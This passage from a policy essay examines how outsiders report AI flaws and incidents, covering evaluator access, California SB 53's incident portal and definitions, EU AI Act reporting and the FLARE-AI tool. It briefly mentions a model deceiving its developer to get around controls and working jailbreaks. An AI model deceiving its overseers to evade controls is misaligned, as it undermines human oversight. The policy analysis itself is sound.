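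Even evaluators with full access would miss much of what ordinary users and affected outsiders see. Evaluators study a few questions at a few companies, often for only weeks or months. They aren't there when a small business connects a model to its accounts, or when someone discovers a failure in a language that the developer barely tests. If an AI agent breaks into an organization, that organization also needs someone to contact.

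Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Choosing the evaluators gives the companies another form of influence, and experts told Reuters that this made them concerned about independence.

Evaluators could help outside reporters more directly by checking how the company handles their reports. An evaluator with access to the logs could take a random sample of rejected reports and rerun the tests on the version of the model each report concerned. This would avoid sending confidential logs to an outside coordinator. None of the four assessments that OpenAI has announced covers its handling of outside reports.

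### Incident reports to governments

California has a public channel for reporting the most serious AI incidents under SB 53, a 2025 law about frontier models, the models trained with the most computing power. The state's emergency services office runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can file confidential reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A report must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a short, plain statement, and say whether it involved a model's internal use at the company.

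Few of the flaws that outsiders find will qualify as critical safety incidents under California's SB 53. The law's definition, reproduced in ETO's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen or altered model weights or by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A working jailbreak that hasn't hurt anyone is not normally an incident under this definition, however dangerous it might become. Outsiders will also rarely be able to tell whether a model has deceived its developer.

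Developers must report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). In late January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to be covered by SB 53. Others are probably covered by now, but outsiders can't easily check because coverage depends on how much computing went into a model, which companies often keep secret.

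SB 53 has no rules about duplicates, automated submissions or how many reports one person can file. The emergency services office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. This protects the office if thousands of chatbot-written reports arrive, but it also means the office could legally leave a real report from the public unread.

The state's first annual report on these incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will cover incidents the office has reviewed, so public reports the office left unread may not appear. A count of all submissions, with the share reviewed, would be more useful to anyone designing a reporting channel. The office could publish both figures without revealing what the reports contain.

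The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, report to national authorities, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. Outsiders can complain to a national authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. Such a complaint differs from a flaw report, because a model can behave dangerously even when its developer hasn't clearly broken a rule. The Act sets no specific rules for duplicate or mass-produced complaints and leaves the authorities to handle them under their own procedures.

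FLARE-AI doesn't produce reports in any particular regulator's required format, though Longpre and colleagues say it could be extended to do so. Someone who witnesses a serious incident in California may therefore have to fill in the state's form as well as the developer's. Connecting the two forms would save the witness time, but it would also let careless or automated senders reach the state with no extra effort. If California connected them, it would be sensible to have a person or a coordinator check each report before forwarding it, except when lives may be at immediate risk.
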